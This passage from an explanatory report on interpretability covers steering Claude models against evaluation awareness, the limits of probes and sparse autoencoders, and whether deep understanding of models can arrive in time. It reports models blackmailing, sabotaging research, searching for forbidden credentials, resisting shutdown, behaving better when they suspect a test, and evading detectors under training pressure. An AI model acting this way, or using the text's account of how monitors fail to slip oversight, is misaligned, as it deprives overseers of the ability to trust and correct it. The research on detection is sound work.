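When Anthropic's researchers repeated the steering on Opus 4.5, the model again talked less about being tested, but its behaviour hardly got worse. In the automated audits it misbehaved modestly more often. Steering with random SAE concepts had a similar though weaker effect, so part of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. In the scenarios designed to tempt an agent, blackmail rose slightly, while research sabotage and framing someone for a crime did not change.

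Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, though it acknowledged that the two experiments used somewhat different vectors and tests. Another possible explanation is that the vectors removed the model's remarks about testing without removing its belief that it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test even when it didn't say so. They used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, at 50 random points in each of the model's responses to the blackmail scenario. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested and substantially reduced its unspoken awareness, but Anthropic reports that the remaining level of unspoken awareness was "fairly high". The threshold was low, since a single suspicious description anywhere in a response counted. Even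 so, the finding makes Opus 4.6's almost perfect behavior under steering harder to interpret, because the model may still have believed that the scenario was a test.

In the audits of Opus 4.6, steering with one of four vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, and the other three had much smaller effects. With that vector, the model misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mainly from cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Anthropic offered both a worrying explanation and a harmless one. The harmless one is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this hypothesis shouldn't be very difficult to test.

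For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated its prompt pairs automatically and steered an earlier version of the model. Anthropic again found that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of that work, the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

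| Model | Steering set-up | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 vectors, strength tuned by hand | From 0% to at most 8–9% on honeypots, to a few percent on research sabotage, none on financial crimes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strength 0.25 of average activation size | Modest rise in audits, slight rise in blackmail, none in two other agent tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strength 0.1 of average activation size | Moderate rise in audits from one of four vectors, near zero in all three agent tests |
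| Claude Mythos Preview | Three new vectors, earlier version of the model | Modest rise in cooperation with misuse, limited effects elsewhere |

The decline did not continue with Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic used the method again on this model, suppressing its sense of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026, nine days after Mythos Preview.

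The method has kept working in the sense that subtracting a vector made each model in the table talk less about tests. It is much less clear whether the method still exposes hidden misbehaviour, because Anthropic changed the vectors, the strengths and the tests between models. A small effect could mean that the model behaves better or that the tool is weaker, and only the check on Opus 4.6 begins to distinguish these explanations.

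Evaluation awareness also remains a problem. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports Anthropic's finding that the model said it was in a test more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos had. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the AI systems doing the evaluating come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

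When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Do probes and SAE concepts hold up?

A steering vector is specific to the model whose activations produced it. Anthropic used the same method on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, including the same two sentences about testing and conversation, but its researchers made a new vector for each model. A vector made from one pair of prompts is easy to replace when a new model makes it obsolete, while an SAE takes far more work. Nanda's team makes the related point that, in everyday use, each extra layer of complexity adds places for bugs, and tools that are too complicated go unused.

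Rebuilding a tool is easy only if researchers can also tell whether the new version works, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. The DeepMind team had predicted that probes built from SAE concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, because people can interpret the concepts they rely on. This proved mostly false in tests. The team mentions one counterexample, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, but even there the SAE was the weaker method on English-only data.

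Anthropic's attempts to detect evaluation awareness have had mixed results. Its researchers took ten responses from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether the four SAE concepts linked to testing could predict which responses were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the concepts predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance.

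For Mythos Preview, the researchers built a probe for awareness of being tested. They used invented prompts, some of which announced a test while others described the same situation without the announcement. They then applied the probe to transcripts from the automated audits, which were unlike those prompts. The probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with a second method, which describes activations in ordinary language. The second method found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, usually unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In a sample of real coding sessions inside the company, it found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. That difference suggests the second method was detecting something real, and it shows how much the results depend on the choice of tool.

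A concept's role can also change as a model trains. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that an SAE trained on one snapshot described other snapshots about equally well. With Mythos Preview, however, the effect of steering with a given concept often changed over the later stages of training. This made it hard to explain a change in behaviour by a concept becoming more or less active. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more.

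One of their experiments shows how this could mislead a monitor. Mythos Preview sometimes searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. When the researchers subtracted an SAE concept for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less and did its task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount of the concept, the model also searched less, because it refused the task more often. In some other settings, adding a little of the concept increased misbehaviour and adding more reduced it. The researchers think the concept represents both the bad action and the judgment that it is bad. A monitor that treated high activity of this concept as a sign of danger would therefore sometimes flag the model when it was refusing.

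Tools that don't look inside the network can also stop working on newer models. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The DeepMind researchers couldn't investigate because outsiders have no access to those models' internals, but they speculated that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve. Reading a model's written reasoning, which revealed the cause in Gemini's case, may also become less dependable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

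### How a proxy task stops tracking its goal

The DeepMind team's hypothetical lie detector, which catches only explicit admissions, shows how a proxy can become misleading over time. If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark include an admission, the detector scores 95%. If a later model admits to only 10 lies in 100, the detector catches only 10% of that model's lies but still scores 95% on the benchmark. Researchers who spent the intervening time improving the score would have learned more about admissions but nothing about strategic deception. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

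Anthropic's tests for misbehaving agents ran into a similar problem. Their scenarios, which include blackmail and framing someone for financial crimes, stand in for extreme situations that a real agent might face. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it explained that the model had often said it recognised the scenarios. Because the test suite consisted of many variations on three basic stories, Anthropic assumed that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer used these tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk. It still ran them, but a low score could mean either that the model was safe or that it recognised the scenario.

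Steering against evaluation awareness is itself a proxy task. If researchers tried many vectors and kept the one that made the model misbehave most, they would favour vectors that remove the model's ethics along with its suspicion that it is being tested. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, recommends optimising only for the suppression of awareness, so that the misbehaviour rate remains a valid measurement. He also found that many vectors stop a model from mentioning testing at all without changing whether it resorts to blackmail. A researcher who judged vectors only by what the model says about tests would count all of these as successes.

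Proxies can also be too easy. In one project, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. Nanda's team admires the work as a test of understanding, but points out that the searchers had a dataset containing obviously suspicious documents that had been used to plant the goal. Some of the winning methods therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and the team thinks it is highly unclear whether they would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal on its own.

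The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their proxies by asking how a proxy could diverge from the North Star, what it fails to capture, and what happens on different data. If it no longer tracks that goal, they should adjust or replace it. The team thinks some problems have no good proxy yet, and that it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until researchers have better examples of models deceiving people without having been set up to do so.

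The team gives the same advice about models that would reason in vectors instead of words. It calls detecting deception in such models extremely important, but it is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively now, so it prefers to wait until they exist. Waiting works if there is enough time to build a detector between the first such model and the first dangerous one. If building a usable detector takes a year and the two models arrive six months apart, the detector will arrive six months after the dangerous model.

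## Why do some hold that understanding must come first?

A researcher who waits for a dangerous kind of model before working out how to check it is betting on finding the method quickly. Those who want understanding first think this is a bad bet. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testers cannot settle whether a capable AI system is deceiving them by watching how it behaves.
2. A fix that nobody understands may fail without warning on a different system.
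3. A partial signal of bad behaviour loses its value once developers select or train models against it.
4. Developers therefore need to understand AI systems before those systems become dangerous.

The steps come from several people, and some of them accept one step without accepting the conclusion.

### What testers can learn from behaviour

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might contain some information, but it shouldn't be trusted much. Similarly, developers find jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, by trying them, so an unsuccessful search doesn't show that none are left.

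Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model always passes their tests, and a deceptive one passes 95% of the time because it recognises tests. After a pass, they should still put the chance of deception at 19%. If they also had a tool that detected half of all deceptive models from their activations and never flagged an honest one, a clean result from it as well would lower the figure to about 11%.

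Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer can look for an error by printing a few values while the program runs, then guessing what happened in between. A debugger pauses the program and shows its internal state, and the programmer often finds that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour.

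A pragmatic researcher can accept all of this, because it is a reason to look inside the network but not yet to understand it completely. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 uncovered misbehaviour that ordinary testing had missed, without anyone first reverse-engineering the model.

The harder objection is that looking inside a model doesn't settle the question either. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) wrote that he used to think interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but came to see that this unfairly held behavioural tests to a standard interpretability would also fail. Superposition tangles concepts together and the best tools make errors, so researchers couldn't be very confident in their readings even if models never tried to hide anything. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin pointed out to Nanda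 that if researchers understood 90% of what a model was doing, the deception could be in the other 10%.

Nanda's example in that interview was a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They seemed to have replaced one fact with another, since the model also gave train directions to Rome. But an edit like this can work by adding a much stronger association while leaving the old one in place. If someone told the model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it would answer Rome. Although the researchers had intervened directly on the network, their results still fitted more than one explanation.

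In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that even a complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't show whether it was dangerous. A concept that responds to guns, for example, may only mean that the model can recognise them. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still take the opportunity when it came. Someone who understood every thought such a model had ever had would find nothing suspicious. Segerie has since become more hopeful about interpretability, but Hubinger's point doesn't depend on how good the tools are.

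To answer Hubinger, researchers would have to predict what a model will do in situations it hasn't met. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out to do this in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC is a non-profit that looks for mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training. Christiano wants to use these explanations to predict, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. A good enough explanation could also let researchers estimate the chance that an incident would look horribly wrong to an investigator, and he expects this estimate to spike when a model starts trying to take over. He concedes that the estimate could miss a takeover the investigator wouldn't notice, and that even asking a stronger version of the question would be far from bulletproof.

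### Fixes that nobody understands

Developers who correct a model's behaviour by trial and error may not know why the correction worked. Gao compares this to fixing software by toggling vaguely relevant settings until the bug goes away. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. People who know why an alignment method works can better predict which changes would break it, and may get some warning before it fails.

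Christiano describes the missing knowledge more concretely. He can generate maths problems at random, give them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and count how many it solves, but he can't predict that number by analysing the network. Physicists and mathematicians can nearly always explain surprising results in their own fields. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, somebody eventually works out why. Without such an explanation for GPT-5.6, nobody knows which change in the problems would make it fail.

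Understanding may not carry over to new systems any better than a fix does. Segerie observed that interpretability researchers mostly explain discoveries that people have already made by other means. Interpretability gave no advance warning in the following two cases. Researchers first noticed that small networks can suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training data, and only then took the networks apart to see why. They learned that language models quickly gain the ability to copy repeated text by measuring performance during training, and interpretability research showed that certain components, called induction heads, appear at the same time.

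In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford professor Christopher Potts uses induction heads to argue the opposite. He credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, which have a different design from the models where researchers first found the heads. This is close to the transfer that Gao hopes for, but the designers of the state space models wanted better performance, and Potts says he has no comparable success in safety to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the last stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible.

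It also matters how likely today's fixes are to break. Gao is sure that many pragmatic approaches will eventually break but doesn't say when. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. A commenter objected that these methods already fail to align current models, and that developers had taken weeks to notice their models hacking other companies. Christiano agrees that current models aren't aligned, but he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder.

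A leading advocate of deep understanding thinks existing methods could in principle be enough in 70–80% of cases. He thinks AI could still take over in many of those cases because developers may apply the methods badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his. By his estimate, deep understanding is a backup plan for a minority of cases. That is a good reason for some people to work on it, but it falls well short of showing that nobody can build safe AI without it.

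### Signals that wear out

If a tool flags deceptive reasoning and developers train a model until the flag stops appearing, they may have removed the deception or taught the model to reason in a way the tool doesn't detect. The tool gives the same reading in both cases. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes this problem for probes and for newer tools that translate activations into English. The model needn't intend to hide anything, because training favours whatever gets the task done without triggering the penalty.

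A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that pragmatic approaches may have a ceiling on their usefulness because they find a signal and optimise against it. Using the signal to choose between approaches makes it less reliable, though more slowly than training on it directly. The commenter expects ambitious interpretability to have a much higher ceiling, because developers who understand what is going wrong can fix the cause, and because a deeper account may be harder to evade.

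One answer is Amodei's proposal that developers treat interpretability like test data, which researchers keep out of training so that it gives an accurate score. He advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on what interpretability tools show. He also warns against using the results too many times to adjust a single training run, since each use leaks a little information about the test into the model.

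However, a company that finds a problem will want to fix it and check again. Suppose a tool catches a deceptive model nine times in ten, and the company retrains after every alarm without ever removing the deception. If each retrained model has an independent one-in-ten chance of going undetected, there is a 65% chance that one will do so within ten rounds. The company would then release that model, believing it had solved the problem.

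Greater understanding would not automatically avoid this problem. Segerie cites the principle that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against interpretability, which applies to ambitious tools as much as to probes. Christiano accepts the challenge. ARC hopes to use its explanations to define what training rewards, so they would have to withstand the training pressure that makes probes unreliable. He considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability quite similar to ARC's work, especially when researchers want solutions strong enough to train against. By that standard, an explanation that passes all of Gao's tests on a finished network might still be inadequate, because it would not have been shown to hold up during training.

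### Several weak tools in place of one strong one

Nanda would rather combine many imperfect safeguards than wait for a single decisive one. Companies would use behavioural tests, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, probes and anything else that helps. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that current lines of research will reach that level for superintelligence, with or without interpretability. He aims to make deception harder and riskier for the AI. He thinks this could make early transformative systems much safer, as they seem likely to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligence.

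Layering tools, like Hobbhahn's combination of safety measures, works best if the layers fail in different cases. If their failures were independent, three tools that each miss half of all deceptive models would together miss one in eight, and ten would miss fewer than one in a thousand.

Christiano expects the failures of different approaches to be highly correlated. Researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour are trying many ideas, but all of them would fail if very capable models always learned to do whatever training rewards. Monitoring and control methods could likewise all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI system points it out. Better detection might reveal the problem without giving developers any good way to fix it.

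Christiano and Nanda disagree less than it may seem, since Nanda also doubts that his layers would hold against a superintelligence. They differ more over which systems to prepare for. Potts takes a position between theirs. If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he thinks behavioural tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

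### Can anyone fully understand a large model?

The commenter who told Gao that no person can keep all of a large AI system in mind also raised practical doubts. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, and some parts work against the network's final answer. Experiments that remove one component at a time can therefore be misleading about what each component does.

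Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the aim of understanding a model's mechanisms is itself mistaken. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules. They doubt that anyone can reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph that a person can work with. If that were possible, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. A compressed account would also lose the rare cases, where the risks often arise.

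Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence includes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend less on mechanistic work and instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to steer a model.

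A useful explanation of a model could be enormous, far longer than a paragraph, as long as people could check it and consult the relevant part. Gao plans to start small. He thinks researchers could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that studying it would teach them a lot about doing the same for GPT-2. Losing rare cases is a more serious problem than length, because an explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour could leave out the situation that matters.

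Potts answers sceptics by comparing neural networks with living things. People design and build neural networks, which are closed and deterministic, so he argues that they should be much easier to understand than organisms, and biologists aren't discouraged. Nanda uses the same comparison to make a more modest claim. In his interview with Wiblin, he called mechanistic interpretability an attempt to be "the biology of AI", a field that can achieve a great deal even if its subject is too complex for anyone to understand fully. The record of biology supports Nanda's version better, since biologists have produced many treatments but have never had a complete account of a cell.

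Christiano avoids the limits of human memory by seeking explanations that people need not understand. He hopes to find them by gradient descent, the automatic search procedure that trains the networks. An explanation of a chess-playing AI should let people predict how often it wins from a given position with less computing power than playing out the games would take, though it would not teach anyone the rules of chess. The estimate should be lower in games where the AI has decided not to play well.

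The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Christiano would consider it a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

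Another commenter doubted that a complete explanation of this kind would be enough. Whether an action is helpful or manipulative depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances, and much of that information isn't in the network. Someone would still have to decide which predictions matter. This is a fair objection to treating understanding as a full solution to alignment, but not to the narrower claim that developers need understanding to discover when a model is deceiving them.

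### From necessary to feasible

Even if all these objections fail and nobody can safely run very capable AI without understanding it, that doesn't mean the understanding will be ready in time or that more researchers should work on it.

If partial tools can't prevent a disaster, pragmatic work in the worked example from the argument for near-term tools is worth nothing under either deadline. Ambitious work is still worth 1 − p, where p is the probability of an early deadline, so it beats pragmatic work whenever p is below 100%. At 90%, however, it is worth only 0.1. Getting companies or governments to wait long enough to bring p down to 80% would double that value. If understanding is necessary and will probably be late, the first priority is therefore to argue for delay. Research still matters, because a delay is wasted if nobody learns anything from it.

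Amodei's own dates leave such a gap. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but a two-year delay from 2027 reaches only 2029. In a footnote, he was quite sceptical that even companies within democratic countries could slow down.

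However, Amodei doesn't claim that complete understanding is necessary. He finds it basically unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how such systems work, and he thinks every advance in interpretability improves the odds. Partial tools also reduce ignorance, so his essay supports both ambitious and pragmatic interpretability.

Nanda sees three options if reliable safeguards for superintelligence aren't available: not building it, relying on less capable AI systems to find better methods, or building it anyway and accepting the risk. None of these requires people to finish reverse-engineering networks first, although under the second, AI systems might do it for them.

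Christiano's case for ambitious work doesn't assume that it will succeed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Counting its smaller contributions as well, he estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also argues against postponing the work until there is a crisis. A slowdown would probably last only months or years, and people would be busy dealing with immediate threats. He thinks it less likely than not that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by four years.

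If ambitious work had a 10% chance of success even under an early deadline, pragmatic work in the original example would be the better choice only when the probability of an early deadline exceeded 89% (0.82 ÷ 0.92). But Christiano's 10% estimate covers all the dates on which superhuman AI might arrive, so his chance of success before an early deadline should be lower. He was also judging his own project.

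The commenter who described a limit to what partial tools can achieve also thinks ambitious interpretability could plausibly arrive in time, because timelines may be longer than a few years, AI might do much of the work, and some existing research is reasonably promising. By "promising", the commenter means that the research could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

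## How long would deep understanding take, and could it arrive in time?

The commenter who thought existing research could lead somewhere after ten years of effort gave a loose estimate of the lead time, and few people have offered a firmer one for fully understanding neural networks. The work of the past four years gives some basis for judging such guesses. Researchers have explained small computations more and more thoroughly and extracted more and more information from large models, but nobody has yet explained a large model thoroughly.

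### From one circuit to millions of concepts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Working back from the output, they replaced one head's activations at a time with activations from a sentence containing other names, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right name relative to the wrong one. Together, the 26 heads they identified find the names mentioned so far, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

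The circuit includes backup heads that copy the name only when researchers disable the usual ones, and it failed the most demanding of the researchers' own tests. It also leaves out one type of component, and the model couldn't do the task when researchers disabled all components of that type after the first layer. This was the most detailed explanation anyone had attempted at the time, and it covered only one kind of sentence in a small model.

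Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to cover far more. Researchers began applying them to language models in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic used them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts there, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the list covered perhaps 3% of them. A list of concepts also doesn't show what the model does with them.

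Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to translate any activation into something readable. In the first six months, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned little about whether this was possible. It had been reducing the SAEs' approximation error, the gap between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them, without knowing how small the gap needed to be. The team learned more from practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. The SAE probes generalised no better than ordinary ones, and SAEs did poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. The team then made SAEs a lower priority.

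It still describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but reports no sign that the approximation error will go away. The error is a bigger problem for ambitious researchers than for pragmatic ones, because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays unexplained.

Anthropic moved from identifying concepts to tracing the connections between them, using a method called circuit tracing. When someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The method also showed a model planning its rhymes ahead when writing poetry. It works on models in commercial use, but each diagram it produces explains one response to one prompt. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model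 to contain millions.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that methods of this kind get readable circuits by hiding complicated computations that researchers only partly understand. A diagram may therefore reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as what the model does.

### Thorough explanations of small models

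Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem by training models to be simple inside. They forced most of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

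The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the point where the string must end. A second circuit works out whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a longer list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Longer lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Gao wants understanding to let researchers predict failures from the mechanism, and this is a small example.

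Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To explain ordinary models, the team is training sparse ones alongside them, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations, but the results so far are preliminary.

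A model could also have a few circuits that are easy to interpret and be hard to interpret everywhere else. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao concedes that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports some progress on this. It explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but does not manage to do the same for an ordinary model.

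The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies a stricter standard to far smaller models. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For ARC, explaining such a model means calculating its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. Estimating, before any analysis, that a model choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time counts as an explanation, but a very poor one.

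To judge better explanations, ARC counts how many bits of surprise they leave. Checking that a number is positive, when it could as easily have been negative, costs one bit. ARC's smallest worked case is a model with ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers:

1. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude (14 bits).
2. In four regions of the space of possible inputs, it checked which of two coefficients was larger (4 bits).
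3. In two other regions, it checked that the two coefficients matched to within one part in 2¹¹ (2 × 11 = 22 bits).

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, and it thinks 40 plausibly qualifies. The analysis gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

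This approach checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially as the computation gets deeper. By exploiting symmetries, ARC has more or less fully understood a model with 32 weights. The next model it studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for instance, tracks the largest number seen up to a moment ago. The researchers used the idea to build by hand a larger model that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the original model's accuracy. Large language models do these tasks easily, so ARC considers full understanding of its tiny models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

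### A partial view of a large model

At the other end of the scale, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) in July 2026, which looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the chance that the model says a given word, either next or later in the text. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from what the model is about to say in one particular text. The lens produces a ranked list of words for each point in the text at each layer.

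These lists often include reasoning steps the model never writes down. When the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French", it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it kept writing in Spanish. Apparently, more deliberate reasoning depends on the concepts the lens reads, while ordinary language processing doesn't.

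The lens is far from a complete explanation of the model. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the concepts it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. That figure understates the concepts' importance, since the model struggles with complex reasoning when researchers suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues list other gaps. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model relates them, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Nobody yet knows what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

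The most serious gap for safety is that well-practised behaviour can bypass the space. If training had reinforced misbehaviour until it became automatic, the lens might not reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring these concepts would be enough. Nanda's part of the commentary includes a successful replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but he doesn't expect it to flag everything important, which he says basically no existing interpretability technique does.

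| Date | Work | Model | What researchers explained | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Name-completion circuit | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads for one kind of sentence | The other main type of component |
| 2024 | SAE concepts | Claude 3 Sonnet | Over 30 million concepts | Perhaps 97% of concepts, and how the model uses them |
| 2025 | Circuit tracing | Commercial Claude models | Steps behind individual responses | Nearly all circuits, and the computations that the method hides |
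| Late 2025 | Sparse circuits | Small models built to be simple | Three circuits in detail | The rest of those models, and most of what happens in ordinary ones |
| January 2026 | AlgZoo | 8 to 1,408 weights | Models with up to 32 weights, more or less fully | The 432-weight model and others |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many concepts that the model is ready to put into words | Automatic processing, and how concepts combine |

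### What the record implies about lead time

This record is hard to extrapolate because projects measure progress differently. Between 2022 and 2025, circuits became far simpler and the tests slightly stricter, but Gao compares his circuits with the 2022 one on behaviours of "roughly similar complexity". Those three years therefore show a great deal of progress in the quality of explanations but almost none in the complexity of the behaviours explained.

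ARC's figures allow a cruder calculation. The model that Nanda used has 27 billion weights, about 840 million times as many as a model with 32. If the largest fully understood model doubled in size every year, it would take about 30 years to grow that much. To get there in ten years, it would have to grow almost eightfold every year, and to get there in five, about 60-fold.

Progress probably won't be that smooth. ARC regards its analysis by hand as a warm-up and is looking for an automatic method. An automatic method that worked on 432 weights might soon work on millions. Still, the calculation suggests that full understanding within ten years depends on finding such a method, since steadily improving the current ones would take much longer. It is very hard to forecast when someone will find one.

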